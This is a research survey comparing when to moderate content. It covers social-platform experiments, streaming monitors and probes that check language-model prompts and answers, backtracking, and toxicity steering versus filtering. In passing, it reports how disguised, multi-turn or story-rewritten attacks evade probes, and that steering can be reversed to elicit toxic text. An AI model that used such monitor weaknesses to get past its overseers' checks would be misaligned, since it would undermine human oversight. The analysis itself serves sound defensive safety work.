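*The Virtues of Moderation* (Grimmelmann, 2015) describes four techniques for running an online community: excluding members, charging for access, organising content and influencing norms. Moderators can use any of them beforehand, to prevent bad behaviour, or afterwards, to clean it up. *The New Governors* (Klonick, 2018), a study of Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, similarly separates moderation before publication from moderation after it. Before publishing an upload, platforms automatically compare it with known images of child sexual abuse. For most other material, they rely on users' reports and human reviewers after publication. The early check works well because a computer can recognise a copy of a known image without understanding its context.

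Under this division, a prompt check counts as early, and so does an answer check that comes before release. The legal and platform literature is therefore mostly about whether to act before or after the commitment point, and less about whether to judge the request or the finished text.

### What happened in field experiments

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) reports a six-week randomised experiment from early 2021 on 219,052 Twitter users who had written at least one offensive reply in English. When users in the treatment group tried to send such a reply, a message showed them the text and let them edit it, delete it or send it anyway. The control group saw no message. The classifier that identified offensive replies rarely flagged inoffensive ones. In an earlier sample of 1,929 flagged replies, most annotators agreed that 95% were toxic.

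The treatment group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies, an average of 5.80 per person compared with 6.20, and their total number of replies didn't change significantly. They sent 69% of the flagged replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. In a sample of 100 revisions, only 37% made the reply less offensive and 3% made it more offensive. In another 18%, the user had merely disguised a swearword, for instance with asterisks. The same classifier also counted the offensive replies at the end, so some of the measured reduction may come from disguised swearwords that it missed.

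The message also affected what people did later. Compared with the control group, 4.3% fewer people in the treatment group wrote a second offensive reply, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. Other people's responses to the flagged replies were also slightly less likely to be offensive (2.9%, compared with 3.1%). These effects are small, but the intervention was mild, since anyone could ignore the message.

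A Reddit experiment intervened even earlier, while people were still typing. In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 97,616 users in 33 communities a feature that checked their drafts against rules written by the moderators, such as a requirement that every title end with a question mark. If a draft broke a rule, the feature showed a message, blocked submission, or both.

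Users with the feature submitted 13% fewer posts, but the number of posts still up after 72 hours rose by 5.8%. Reddit's automatic moderation tool removed 34.9% fewer of their posts, while removals by human moderators didn't change significantly. This is consistent with early rules catching problems that are visible in a few characters and missing those that require judgement. But the rules described in the paper mostly concern format and topic, so the results may not apply to abuse.

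Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, tested a slow filter and a fast one in two randomised trials with 100,000 users each (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026, *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*). In the first, Nextdoor hid a comment only after a user had reported it and a model had predicted that moderators would want it removed. Views of offensive comments fell by only 12%, probably because people had often read them before the filter acted. In the second, Nextdoor scored posts and comments almost immediately after they were created and kept those above a toxicity threshold out of the newsfeed. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

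Timing doesn't explain the whole difference, because the trials used different classifiers, covered different countries and measured views of different things (comments in the first, posts in the second). The 95% figure also overstates the filter's success. The same score decided what to hide and what counted as offensive, so any abuse the classifier missed is left out. But a system that waits for a report can't prevent the views that lead to the report. The successful filter judged finished text, as an answer check does, and did so before most people could read it.

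Hiding offensive content had no clear effect on how often people visited Nextdoor or what they posted, even in the second trial. Deleting content may have more effect. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, 2022) examines 412 million Facebook comments using a regression discontinuity design, which compares comments that scored just high enough to trigger automatic moderation with those just below the threshold, which should otherwise be similar. In threads of up to 20 comments, deletion reduced later rule-breaking, even by other participants. People whose comments were deleted also broke fewer rules and commented less, but the drop in rule-breaking lasted longer, which suggests that deletion discouraged rule-breaking more than commenting. Hiding comments had small and statistically insignificant effects.

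Grüning and Katsaros point out that Facebook notified authors when it deleted their comments, and this may explain the difference. Late action can prevent future harm if the author finds out about it and changes their behaviour.

### Where the comparison with human posters fails

A deployed model doesn't normally learn from a blocked answer, so it will write the same thing in the next conversation unless the developer trains it on that answer. The lasting effects on Twitter and Facebook therefore have no direct counterpart in a chatbot, and a threat of penalties can only work on the people who build or operate it. The effect on exposure, where Nextdoor's fast filter did so well, does carry over.

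Another difference is that the user writes the request but the model writes the answer. Twitter's classifier judged text that the user had written and was about to send. Checking a prompt is most like blocking a reply because of the tweet it responds to, which few people would consider a sensible way to find offensive replies.

Blocking a human's post silences its author, whereas blocking a model's answer mainly affects the person who asked for it. A model's answer is also much easier to replace. Most Twitter users declined to revise their replies, but a model can produce a new version almost immediately, as in the Microsoft rewriting test. The case for outright blocking is therefore weaker for models than for social networks, where a moderator can't write a better post for the user.

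Users learn, and some will try to get around a filter. In *Robust Content Moderation*, Kominers and Shapiro (2024) study a moderator who can block, label or alter messages but can't control what senders try next or how readers respond. They prove that the moderator can reliably change what readers do only by removing information that the readers can't reconstruct. Blocking plain instructions for building a bomb isn't enough, for example, because a sender could put the same instructions in a cipher. A warning label wouldn't stop a reader who wants to build the bomb. If people also need the same information to make a useful fertiliser, any policy that reliably prevents the bombs will also prevent some of the fertiliser production.

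### Features that might predict the better timing

The following features could help predict when to act, and each comes with a prediction that an experiment could prove wrong. The features can conflict, as in the bomb example, where the severity of the harm is a reason to act early but the value of the fertiliser is a reason to wait for better evidence.

- Where the evidence of harm lies: in the prompt, the answer, the model's internal activations, or many outputs together. The best check should come at the point where further evidence stops improving the decision. To test this, researchers can train separate classifiers on each kind of evidence and compare their recall at the same false-positive rate. If the prompt alone does as well as the whole exchange, there is no reason to wait for the answer.
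- Whether the harm can be undone. If a correction or deletion repairs most of the damage, a check after release should do almost as well as one before it. The test is to compare the damage that remains after a prompt correction with the damage when nobody intervenes.
- How severe the harm is. The worse a harmful answer is relative to a needless refusal (the ratio C in the earlier break-even example), the more worthwhile it should be to add a prompt check to an answer check. Researchers can rescore existing results with different values of C and see whether the best arrangement changes.
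- Whether the harm sits in a few words or depends on context. A classifier can judge isolated sentences first and then the full exchange. If its recall hardly improves, a check during writing should be enough. If it improves a lot, the check should wait.
- Whether someone is trying to hide the harm. Researchers can write each harmful request once plainly and once in disguise, and measure how much recall each check loses. A disguised request should hurt a prompt check more than an exchange check, unless the answer is in disguise too.
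- What a needless block costs. This depends on how many blocked users would have received a useful answer, how much they needed it, and whether they can still get it by rewording the question. The more they lose, the more an operator should gain by waiting for the answer, or by rewriting it instead of blocking it.

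## How early does a harmful answer show itself?

Checking an answer only once it is complete delays the reader unnecessarily if the harm is clear from the first sentence, but an earlier check is unreliable if the harm only becomes clear near the end. Researchers can measure how early the harm becomes clear by giving a classifier longer and longer portions of the same answer and recording when it first detects the harm. Most of the evidence comes from streaming monitors.

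### How a streaming monitor works

A typical monitor reads the prompt and then each token of the answer as it arrives. A language model inside the monitor turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A small extra layer, the classification head, converts those numbers into a probability of harm. A stopping rule then determines whether the evidence is strong enough to interrupt the answer.

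To train the head, developers need to know where in an answer the harm begins, but most datasets only label whole answers. For their Streaming Content Monitor, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025, *From Judgment to Interference*) used a language model to mark the harmful sentences in each answer, then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. This gave them about 29,000 annotated pairs of prompts and answers. The labels are crude, since "kitchen" counts as harmful if it appears in a recipe for poison.

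The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a more careful method, used for the streaming version of Qwen3Guard. The developers cut each harmful answer off after a given token and had several models continue it. They marked that token as the start of the harm if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model classified the text up to that point as unsafe. They added the second condition because some models will write a harmful continuation of almost anything.

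Under this method, "To build a bomb, first you must" may still count as safe, because it contains no instructions yet. *Predict, Don't React* describes StreamGuard, a monitor that forecasts the harm instead. Its training target for each unfinished answer is the average harm score of 16 possible continuations:

V(x, y so far) ≈ (1/16) × Σ harm(x, y so far + continuation m), for m = 1 to 16.

A prompt check has to rely on the same kind of average, but here part of the answer is already fixed. As the answer grows, fewer continuations remain possible and the forecast becomes more certain. *FreoStream* (2026) also uses predicted continuations, and trains its guard on short explanations that compare the prediction with what the model wrote.

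The stopping rule matters because a streaming monitor can make a mistake at every token. Suppose it stops at the first flagged token and wrongly flags each harmless token with probability a. If the errors are independent, it will interrupt a harmless answer of n tokens with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. With a = 0.5% and n = 160, that is 55%. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but a monitor with this rule still needs a tiny error rate to be usable. Qwen3Guard therefore stops only after two flagged tokens in a row.

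The Streaming Content Monitor stops an answer after detecting k harmful tokens in total, and the operator chooses k. As Li and colleagues raised k from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. They suggest a low k for a children's service and a higher one for customer support. A higher k also lets the reader see more harmful words before the answer stops.

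The opening of an answer can make it look safer or more harmful than it is. One answer in the data begins by explaining that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, continues with "However", and then gives a step-by-step guide. Other answers repeat an ugly claim to refute it, so they look worse at the start than at the end.

### How much of the answer does a monitor need?

The Streaming Content Monitor read an average of 18% of a harmful answer before stopping it. It caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. Its largest version had a macro F1 of 97.5 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers).

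Training on unfinished text made a large difference. A classifier built on the same model but trained only on complete answers scored 92.8 on complete answers. When Li and colleagues applied it to answers as they were being generated, it scored 78.6 and interrupted 37% of the harmless ones.

In this dataset, though, the prompt alone often indicates whether the answer will be harmful. About 99% of the harmful answers follow harmful prompts, compared with 37% of the harmless answers. A rule that flagged every harmful prompt would have a recall of 99% and a precision of 68% before the model started its answer. The classifier trained on complete answers did about as well, with a recall of 98% and a precision of 68%. The Streaming Content Monitor reached 97% on both, so reading the answer helps, but the prompt may account for some of the monitor's speed.

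A classifier seems to lose little accuracy when it reads only part of the text. The largest streaming Qwen3Guard model has an average F1 of 81.1 on English answers, about three points below the version that reads complete answers. On Chinese answers it scores 85.0, about two points below that version.

To measure delay, the Qwen Team had people mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers. In about 86% of them, the monitor's first flag fell within that sentence. *Predict, Don't React* used the same answers and counted any flag up to the end of the marked sentence as on time. StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of the answers on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard flagged 89.9% on time and 2.2% late, and missed 7.9%.

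These results sound better than they are, because in 91% of the answers the first sentence is already unsafe. The test mostly measures whether a monitor detects an answer that is harmful from the start. Only about 73 of the 813 answers begin harmlessly and turn harmful later, which should be the hardest case for a streaming monitor.

StreamGuard acted earlier when its developers trained it on the worst of the 16 continuations instead of the average. It was on time for 95.1% of the answers, but it also flagged 6.8% of a set of harmless answers that resemble harmful ones, up from 4.5%.

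Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, tested a monitor that makes a decision at the end of each sentence. They report the share of harmful answers it had flagged after one, two, four and six sentences, and the share of harmless answers it flagged at any point:

| Test set | 1 sentence | 2 sentences | 4 sentences | 6 sentences | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 76.3% | 83.5% | 89.7% | 93.2% | 7.9% |
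| Safe-RLHF | 96.4% | 98.3% | 99.1% | 99.7% | 15.2% |
| XSTest | 89.7% | 92.3% | 96.2% | 100% | 4.6% |
| WildGuardTest | 83.5% | 88.7% | 92.6% | 94.4% | 4.5% |
| StreamSafe | 54.6% | 89.8% | 96.3% | 99.8% | 4.8% |

The average after two sentences is 90.5%. StreamSafe, which the authors built, includes reasoning as well as answers, and this may be why the first sentence reveals less there. A flag counts as a success if the answer turns out to be harmful, even if no harm had appeared when the flag was raised.

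How early harm can be detected also depends on the monitor. On WildGuardTest, SentGuard caught 54% of harmful answers after one sentence when Yu and colleagues trained it only on complete answers, and 83% when they added unfinished answers to the training data. On StreamSafe, GPT-5.5, which had no special training for the task, caught 19% of harmful answers after one sentence and 89% after six.

SentGuard flagged an average of 7.4% of the harmless answers in the test sets, and in use it would interrupt each answer it flagged. The test sets contain many borderline cases, so the rate should be lower on ordinary traffic, but most operators could accept it only if it were much lower.

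### A monitor without token labels

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, avoid token labels altogether. They start with a guard model that normally judges complete text and pass its hidden states through a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that re-expresses each hidden state as a large set of features, of which only a few are active at a time, and many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For each feature they compute

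s = (mean on harmful examples − mean on harmless examples) / (sum of the two standard deviations),

and keep the features with the highest scores, typically 32. The monitor then adds up these features' activations at each token, weighted by s, and interrupts if the total passes a threshold. It needs only labels for whole examples.

NExT-Guard's F1 averaged 84.3 across three sets of answers, compared with 77.0 for the best of the other streaming monitors. The whole lead comes from SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and that monitor scored 63.7. On the other two sets, NExT-Guard averaged about 82 and that monitor about 84. The method looks like an efficient way to match existing monitors, but it hasn't been proven better than them.

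In the paper's timing test, people marked the first harmful token in each of 300 answers. NExT-Guard tended to stop close to that token, while Qwen3Guard and the Streaming Content Monitor often stopped well before it. Fang and colleagues attribute the early stops to overreaction to keywords. They may be right, but all 300 answers did turn harmful, so the early stops could equally be correct predictions. Testing the systems on harmless answers with the same openings would distinguish the two explanations.

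The main timing results in all these papers pool different kinds of harm. SentGuard labels its training data with eight categories but reports its results by dataset. Qwen3Guard puts insults, hate speech and bias into a single category, "unethical acts", and gives no delay for any category. Fang and colleagues test how well individual features detect violence, sexual content, privacy violations and criminal planning, but not how early. These experiments don't test whether an insult shows itself in a word or two, or whether instructions become dangerous gradually, though one would expect both.

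### Warnings before the first word

A model processes the entire prompt before it picks its first token. In doing so, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token of the prompt at each of its layers. A probe reads these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each token's activations xⱼ by a list of learned weights w and averages the results over the n tokens:

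score = (1/n) × Σ w·xⱼ, and P(harm) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score + b)).

Developers learn w and the constant b from labelled examples, and choose a threshold above which the system intervenes. The probe adds almost no computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The main difficulty was long prompts, in which averaging the token scores dilutes a short attack. Suppose a prompt contains 950 harmless tokens that each score −1 and a 50-token attack that scores 4 per token. The average is −0.75, so with b = 0 the probe would estimate only a 32% chance of harm. The dilution is much worse in a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens. The linear probe missed 14% of short attacks, but 99% of attacks in prompts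 padded with large amounts of code.

The probe that the team selected for further tests takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. It missed 9% of short attacks and 3% of long ones, although its training data contained no very long prompts. Its error was 2.6% on a combined measure that gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, had an error of 2.0% but cost more than 10,000 times as much.

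A good compromise is to run the probe on every prompt and send the uncertain cases to Flash. When the system sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, its error was lower than that of either classifier alone, although the margins of error overlap. Google has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

The probe did worse when attackers disguised their intentions. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively.

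These probes are a low-compute check on the prompt, since Kramár and colleagues trained them to recognise harmful requests, not to predict whether Gemini would comply. To predict the answer, developers would have to train the probe on what the model went on to write. The study also covers only cyberattacks, so it can't show whether the same approach would work for insults or privacy leaks.

### Does a reasoning trace reveal more?

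An operator can also use a reasoning trace to predict the answer before the model starts writing it. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) includes a simple version of this task, in which a language model reads only the trace and predicts in one word whether the final response will be safe or harmful.

The reasoning trace may often add little. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) compared models' final decisions with and without reasoning and found that they matched on 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the prompt set. Reasoning also didn't consistently make the models both safer and more helpful. Three models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning) became more likely to comply when they shouldn't, while GPT-OSS-20B shifted the other way.

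This suggests that a check just before the trace could predict most outcomes about as well as one just after it. But agreement is a weak test, because many prompts are so clearly innocent or dangerous that any method would give the same result. Waiting for the trace makes sense for the other 3% to 30% of prompts.

Traces are also harder to judge than answers. *ReasoningShield* (2025) reports that unsafe traces more often lead to unsafe answers, but that existing guard models struggle to find the risks in them. A trace is long, full of trial and error, and may contradict itself. A model might set out a dangerous plan and then reject it, so a monitor that stops the model at the plan would prevent a refusal.

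The Qwen Team tested its streaming monitor on 569 samples that contained both reasoning and an answer. The monitor detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. If the user can't see the reasoning, this delay is harmless because the answer hasn't been shown yet.

### What to do when harm appears halfway

Stopping the answer limits the damage and takes less computing than any other response. SentGuard stopped harmful answers in WildGuardTest after 5% of their tokens, saving an average of 451 tokens each. But if the system has been showing the text as it was generated, the reader can still see everything before the stop. This matters more for insults than for instructions, because the first tenth of an answer may be enough to insult someone but too little to be useful as instructions. If an answer quotes a racist claim to rebut it, a badly timed stop leaves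 the claim on the screen without the rebuttal.

An operator can avoid much of this by holding back a little text. SentGuard checks each sentence before showing it to the reader, while the model writes the next one. Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying answers, which averaged 160 tokens, in 16 short pieces. Each check took 0.036 seconds. Pausing the model for every check would add 0.58 seconds in total, but running the checks while the model wrote added only 0.036 seconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second. The reader also waits for the model to write the first piece, which takes about a quarter of a second at 40 tokens per second.

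Retraction means showing text immediately and deleting it if a later check fails. It doesn't delay innocent readers, but Li and colleagues point out that the harmful text reaches the user before it is withdrawn. People read roughly four words a second, much more slowly than most models write, so a quick deletion might sometimes remove the harmful part before the reader gets to it. Deletion does little good if the text is a neighbour's phone number and the reader has taken a screenshot, or if a program receives the text instead of a person. Nextdoor's slow filter is an example of how little late removal can achieve.

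The remaining option is to backtrack and write a better answer. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) trains a model to produce a special reset token when its draft is unsafe. The model then starts again with the unsafe draft still in its context, and the system deletes that draft before returning the answer. The second attempt is almost always safe.

Restarting the whole answer is wasteful if only one phrase in several pages is at fault, so *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) lets the model return to any point and replace the text from there. The operator can also set how readily the model backtracks for each policy, so a children's service could be stricter about swearing than a novelist's assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model outputs the type of violation and how far back to go, so it doesn't have to copy out the faulty passage.

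These methods depend on the model detecting its own mistake, but the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a version that uses an external monitor, built on a system called CARE. The system holds back 40 tokens, rewinds when the monitor flags a problem, and tries again up to five times. On prompts that were mostly attacks, the share of safe responses from Qwen3-4B rose from 47.5% to 85.7% without reasoning, and from 43.8% to 72.0% with it. An automatic judge also rated the responses as better. The average extra wait was 70 tokens without reasoning and 101 with it, or roughly two seconds at 40 tokens per second. The wait should be much shorter on ordinary traffic, because the system would rarely rewind.

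The model can rewrite harmful text without the reader noticing only while that text is still in the buffer. After that, a rewrite retracts text already shown to the reader. The buffer must therefore hold everything generated from the first harmful word until the monitor detects the harm. A sentence may be enough for an insult, but if the harm emerges only from the answer as a whole, the buffer has to hold the whole answer, and the reader waits as long as for an ordinary answer check.

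## Is toxic language better steered away during writing or filtered afterwards?

An insult usually fits in a sentence, so an operator who checks each sentence before releasing it can filter out most insults. Decoding-time steering instead makes the model unlikely to write the insult. Toxic language was one of the first problems researchers applied steering to, and they have compared the two methods directly.

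### Harmless prompts can lead to toxic text

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) cut 100,000 sentences from English web pages in half and had five language models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, continue the first halves. Each model wrote 25 continuations of each first half, up to 20 tokens long. The researchers scored the text with Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic, and counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic.

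By this measure, about 77,000 of the prompts were harmless. Depending on the model, 44% to 60% of these led to toxic text at least once in 25 tries, compared with 82% to 90% of the toxic prompts. Some of the worst harmless-looking prompts contained an opening quotation mark or ended partway through a phrase such as "full of".

A check that blocked only toxic prompts would therefore miss all the abuse that follows harmless ones. Blocking every risky prompt would also block about half of the harmless ones. But the five models had little or no training to avoid abuse, so the rates should be much lower for a modern chatbot.

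### How steering works

PPLM, an early method introduced by Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) in *Plug and Play Language Models*, uses a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states. At each step, PPLM uses the classifier's gradient to find a small change to those states that would make the text look less toxic, and makes that change before the model picks its next token. When Gehman and colleagues tried it on GPT-2, the share of harmless prompts that led to toxic text fell from 48% to 17%. Part of that fall came from sampling only ten continuations per prompt with PPLM instead of 25. PPLM also took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2. Banning a list of swearwords was much simpler but only reduced the share to 43%.

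*GeDi* (2020) avoids the gradients by using a second, smaller language model that can imitate either toxic or non-toxic text. If a word is much more likely in the toxic style than in the non-toxic one, Bayes' rule implies that it probably belongs to toxic text, so GeDi lowers the word's probability in the main model.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two extra models. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, the expert, on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. They fine-tuned another, the anti-expert, on about 160,000 comments that at least half the annotators had marked as toxic. For each possible next token, the main model gives a score z, the expert a score z⁺ and the anti-expert a score z⁻. The system then picks the next token with probability

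P = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)).

The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier α sets the strength of the steering, and Liu and colleagues used α = 2. Here is an example with three candidate words:

| Candidate | Model's score z | Probability before | z⁺ − z⁻ | New score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
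| Insult | 2.0 | 51% | −1.5 | −1.0 | 3% |
| Mild word | 1.5 | 31% | 0 | 1.5 | 37% |
| Neutral word | 1.0 | 19% | +0.5 | 2.0 | 60% |

Both models learned from online comments, so subtracting one model's score from the other's mostly cancels out whatever is typical of comments in general and leaves the difference between toxic and non-toxic ones. The insult is still possible, so steering makes toxic text rarer but doesn't eliminate it.

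On 10,000 harmless prompts with 25 continuations each, DExperts reduced the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation from 52% to 13%. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to a larger model, rose from 25.5 to 32.4. A rise usually means less fluent writing, but human annotators rated the steered text as fluent as the original. They also rated it less toxic than the original 10% more often than the reverse. The improvement looks much smaller in this test because each comparison used randomly chosen continuations, most of which were probably harmless with or without steering.

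The extra models can be smaller than the main one, and they need only its output scores. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3 this way even though OpenAI revealed only the top 100 candidates for each token. The share of prompts that led to toxic text fell from 52% to 11%. An anti-expert trained on only about 650 toxic comments roughly matched GeDi.

### Newer methods are faster, but less consistent than they look

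DExperts has to run three models for every token. In *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed SASA, which uses less compute because it needs only the main model. They found a boundary between toxic and non-toxic text in that model's hidden states. SASA raises the probability of each token according to how far it would move the text towards the non-toxic side.

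Ko and colleagues compared SASA with RAD, which uses a separate reward model to score candidate tokens. On prompts chosen because they tend to provoke abuse, 97% led the raw Llama-2-7B model to write something toxic at least once in 25 tries. RAD cut this share to 50% and SASA to 45%, with similar perplexity. Generating the text took 2.9 hours without steering, 3.1 hours with SASA and 5.6 hours with RAD, although neither method had been fully optimised. SASA worked better on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, where it cut the share from 89% to 17%.

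However, these results depend heavily on the test. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, re-ran several methods on GPT-2 Large with 1,199 difficult prompts. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, to a low 0.1, and took three continuations per prompt. Some of their results:

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
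|---|---|---|
| No steering | 63.9% | 4.13 |
| DExperts | 56.2% | 4.18 |
| SASA, strongest setting | 62.1% | 4.20 |
| GeDi | 25.0% | 7.46 |
| RAD, strongest setting | 4.6% | 7.21 |
| TIDE | 0.3% | 5.53 |

DExperts and SASA barely helped, although both had done well in their own papers. Saglam and Kalogerias attribute SASA's failure to the low temperature. When the model is almost certain of its next token, a modest adjustment doesn't change the choice. *UniDetox* (2025) also found that DExperts worked poorly on OPT-6.7B but better on other models. An operator therefore can't assume that a published result will carry over to a different model or setting.

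TIDE is Saglam and Kalogerias's own method, and it is closer to filtering than its place in the table suggests. It generates trial continuations from slightly altered versions of the prompt's internal representation, scores each one with Perspective, and moves the representation in the direction that lowers the score, stopping when the score falls below 0.5. On Llama 3.1-8B, each step takes 17 trial continuations, and the whole process takes up to 9 seconds, compared with about 1 second for RAD.

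The 0.3% figure also makes TIDE look better than it is, because Perspective both guides the search and scores the result. A medium setting of RAD had the same average toxicity score as TIDE, 0.122, but 6.6% of its prompts led to text scoring above the 0.5 threshold. TIDE still beat the other methods when a different classifier scored the output.

Most other recent work uses activation steering, which shifts the model's hidden states away from a direction associated with toxic text. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) reports reducing toxicity by up to a factor of 8.2 on Gemma2-2B. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) reports up to 43% less toxicity than an earlier activation method. *DSCD* (2025), which adjusts the output using the model's middle layers, adds about 2% to the running time of 7-billion-parameter models.

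The main drawback of steering at a constant strength is that it also affects harmless text. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) shows that fluency and exam scores fall sharply as steering gets stronger, and proposes adapting the strength to the context. *GAPS* (2026) found that steering only where the context calls for it keeps text more fluent at the same level of toxicity. Such a conditional method is in effect a streaming monitor that steers the model instead of stopping it, so its performance is limited by how accurately it detects when to steer.

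### Filtering and trying again

The main alternative is to let the model write without steering, score the draft for toxicity, and ask for another if the score is too high. If each draft independently has a 20% chance of being toxic and the filter is perfect, allowing up to four drafts leaves 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of prompts without a clean answer and takes only about 1.25 drafts per prompt on average.

In theory, perfect steering and perfect filtering produce the same text. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, express the ideal form of steering as

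P(next token given a clean answer) = P(next token) × P(clean answer given next token) / P(clean answer),

where every probability also depends on the prompt and the text so far. A model that followed this rule would write each clean answer exactly as often as a model that drafts freely until a draft passes. The practical difference is that steering has to estimate the chance of a clean answer from an unfinished one, while a filter can read the whole draft. In exchange, steering needs only one draft.

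The figure of 0.16% is too optimistic for two reasons. First, some prompts lead to toxic text more often than others. Suppose a quarter of prompts do so 80% of the time and the rest never do. The average risk per draft is still 20%, but about 10% of all prompts have no clean answer after four tries. Second, real filters make mistakes. If 20% of drafts are toxic, and a filter catches 90% of those but wrongly rejects 1% of clean ones, about 2.5% of the answers it passes are toxic. Allowing more tries doesn't lower that share.

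Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, compared filtering with PPLM on the same 1.4-billion-parameter model. Their filter allowed up to four drafts and, if none passed, returned the least toxic. They used one classifier to filter and another, Perspective, to judge the results. The table shows the share of prompts with toxic text at least once in 25 outputs:

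| Arrangement | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44% | 87% |
| PPLM | 25% | 76% |
| Filter, up to four drafts | 5% | 31% |
| PPLM and filter | 3% | 23% |

Filtering was clearly better than PPLM, but 31% is still far above the ideal. If every toxic prompt carried the same risk, an 87% chance of at least one toxic output in 25 would mean that about 8% of drafts were toxic. A perfect filter choosing among four drafts for each output should then have reduced the 87% to about 0.1%. The gap is probably there because some prompts lead to abuse almost every time and because the two classifiers disagree about what is toxic. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, picked the least toxic of ten drafts and still had poor results on toxic prompts, because GPT-2 rarely wrote a clean continuation to choose from.

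A better steering method can reduce toxicity more than filtering does. Ahmed and colleagues tested one that drafts a rough continuation for each likely next token and estimates how toxic the result would be. On 400 prompts, Llama-3.2 1B wrote something toxic at least once in ten tries for 37% of prompts. Picking the best of several complete drafts reduced this to 2.75%, and steering reduced it to 0.25%, with slightly better perplexity (14.9, compared with 15.5). However, the difference between the two methods is only ten prompts, and the researchers evaluated both with the same classifier they used to guide them.

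The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, trying to make the model write toxic text from harmless prompts. Steering succeeded for 88% of the prompts and picking from drafts for only 37%. Picking works only if at least one draft is toxic, and the model rarely writes toxic drafts from harmless prompts. By the same reasoning, steering should have its largest advantage when the model rarely writes clean text.

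### Side effects on minority language

Xu and colleagues also tested how detoxification affects harmless text by and about minorities, by measuring how well GPT-2 could predict real tweets before and after. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

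Stronger steering widened the performance gap between dialects. Without steering, GPT-2 was about three times worse at predicting African-American English than White-Aligned English. With GeDi steering at a high setting, it was almost 400 times worse. When people compared continuations of tweets in the two dialects, the detoxified models went off topic more often after African-American English. That test used only 50 prompts per dialect, but the effect appeared for every method.

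The problem comes from the data. Many annotators don't know African-American English and misread it as hostile, and identity words appear often in toxic comments because so much abuse targets minorities. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews this research and reports that classifiers trained on such data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African-American English offensive. Telling annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in made them less likely to call it offensive.

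A filter built on the same data has the same bias, but the bias barely shows up in perplexity. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts at least a share ε of drafts, it can raise the loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) by at most −ln(ε)/n for a text of n tokens. With ε = 1% and n = 100, the limit is 0.046, which is tiny compared with their model's ordinary loss of 2.4. A filter could reject every draft that mentions an actress and still barely raise the loss. Comparing steering and filtering by perplexity alone can therefore make filtering look fairer than it is.

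Human ratings are more informative than Perspective's toxicity scores. After strong detoxification, Perspective still rated some continuations as probably toxic, but people judged most of these harmless. Among the flagged continuations from a model trained only on web pages with very low toxicity scores, 30% contained the word "gay". Once toxicity scores are very low, reducing them further may mostly remove harmless text about minorities.

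It isn't clear that newer methods avoid these side effects. Ko and colleagues checked for one kind of bias and found that Llama-2 wrote toxic text for 6.6% of prompts about actresses and 3.1% of prompts about actors. Both RAD and SASA evened out the rates, but this check doesn't measure whether the steered model still writes well about women or in other dialects. The conditional methods should do less damage, because they are meant to leave harmless text alone. However, *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* and *GAPS* test this with Wikipedia text and exam questions, which contain little dialect. If the component that decides when to steer treats African-American English as a sign of toxicity, the same side effects will return.

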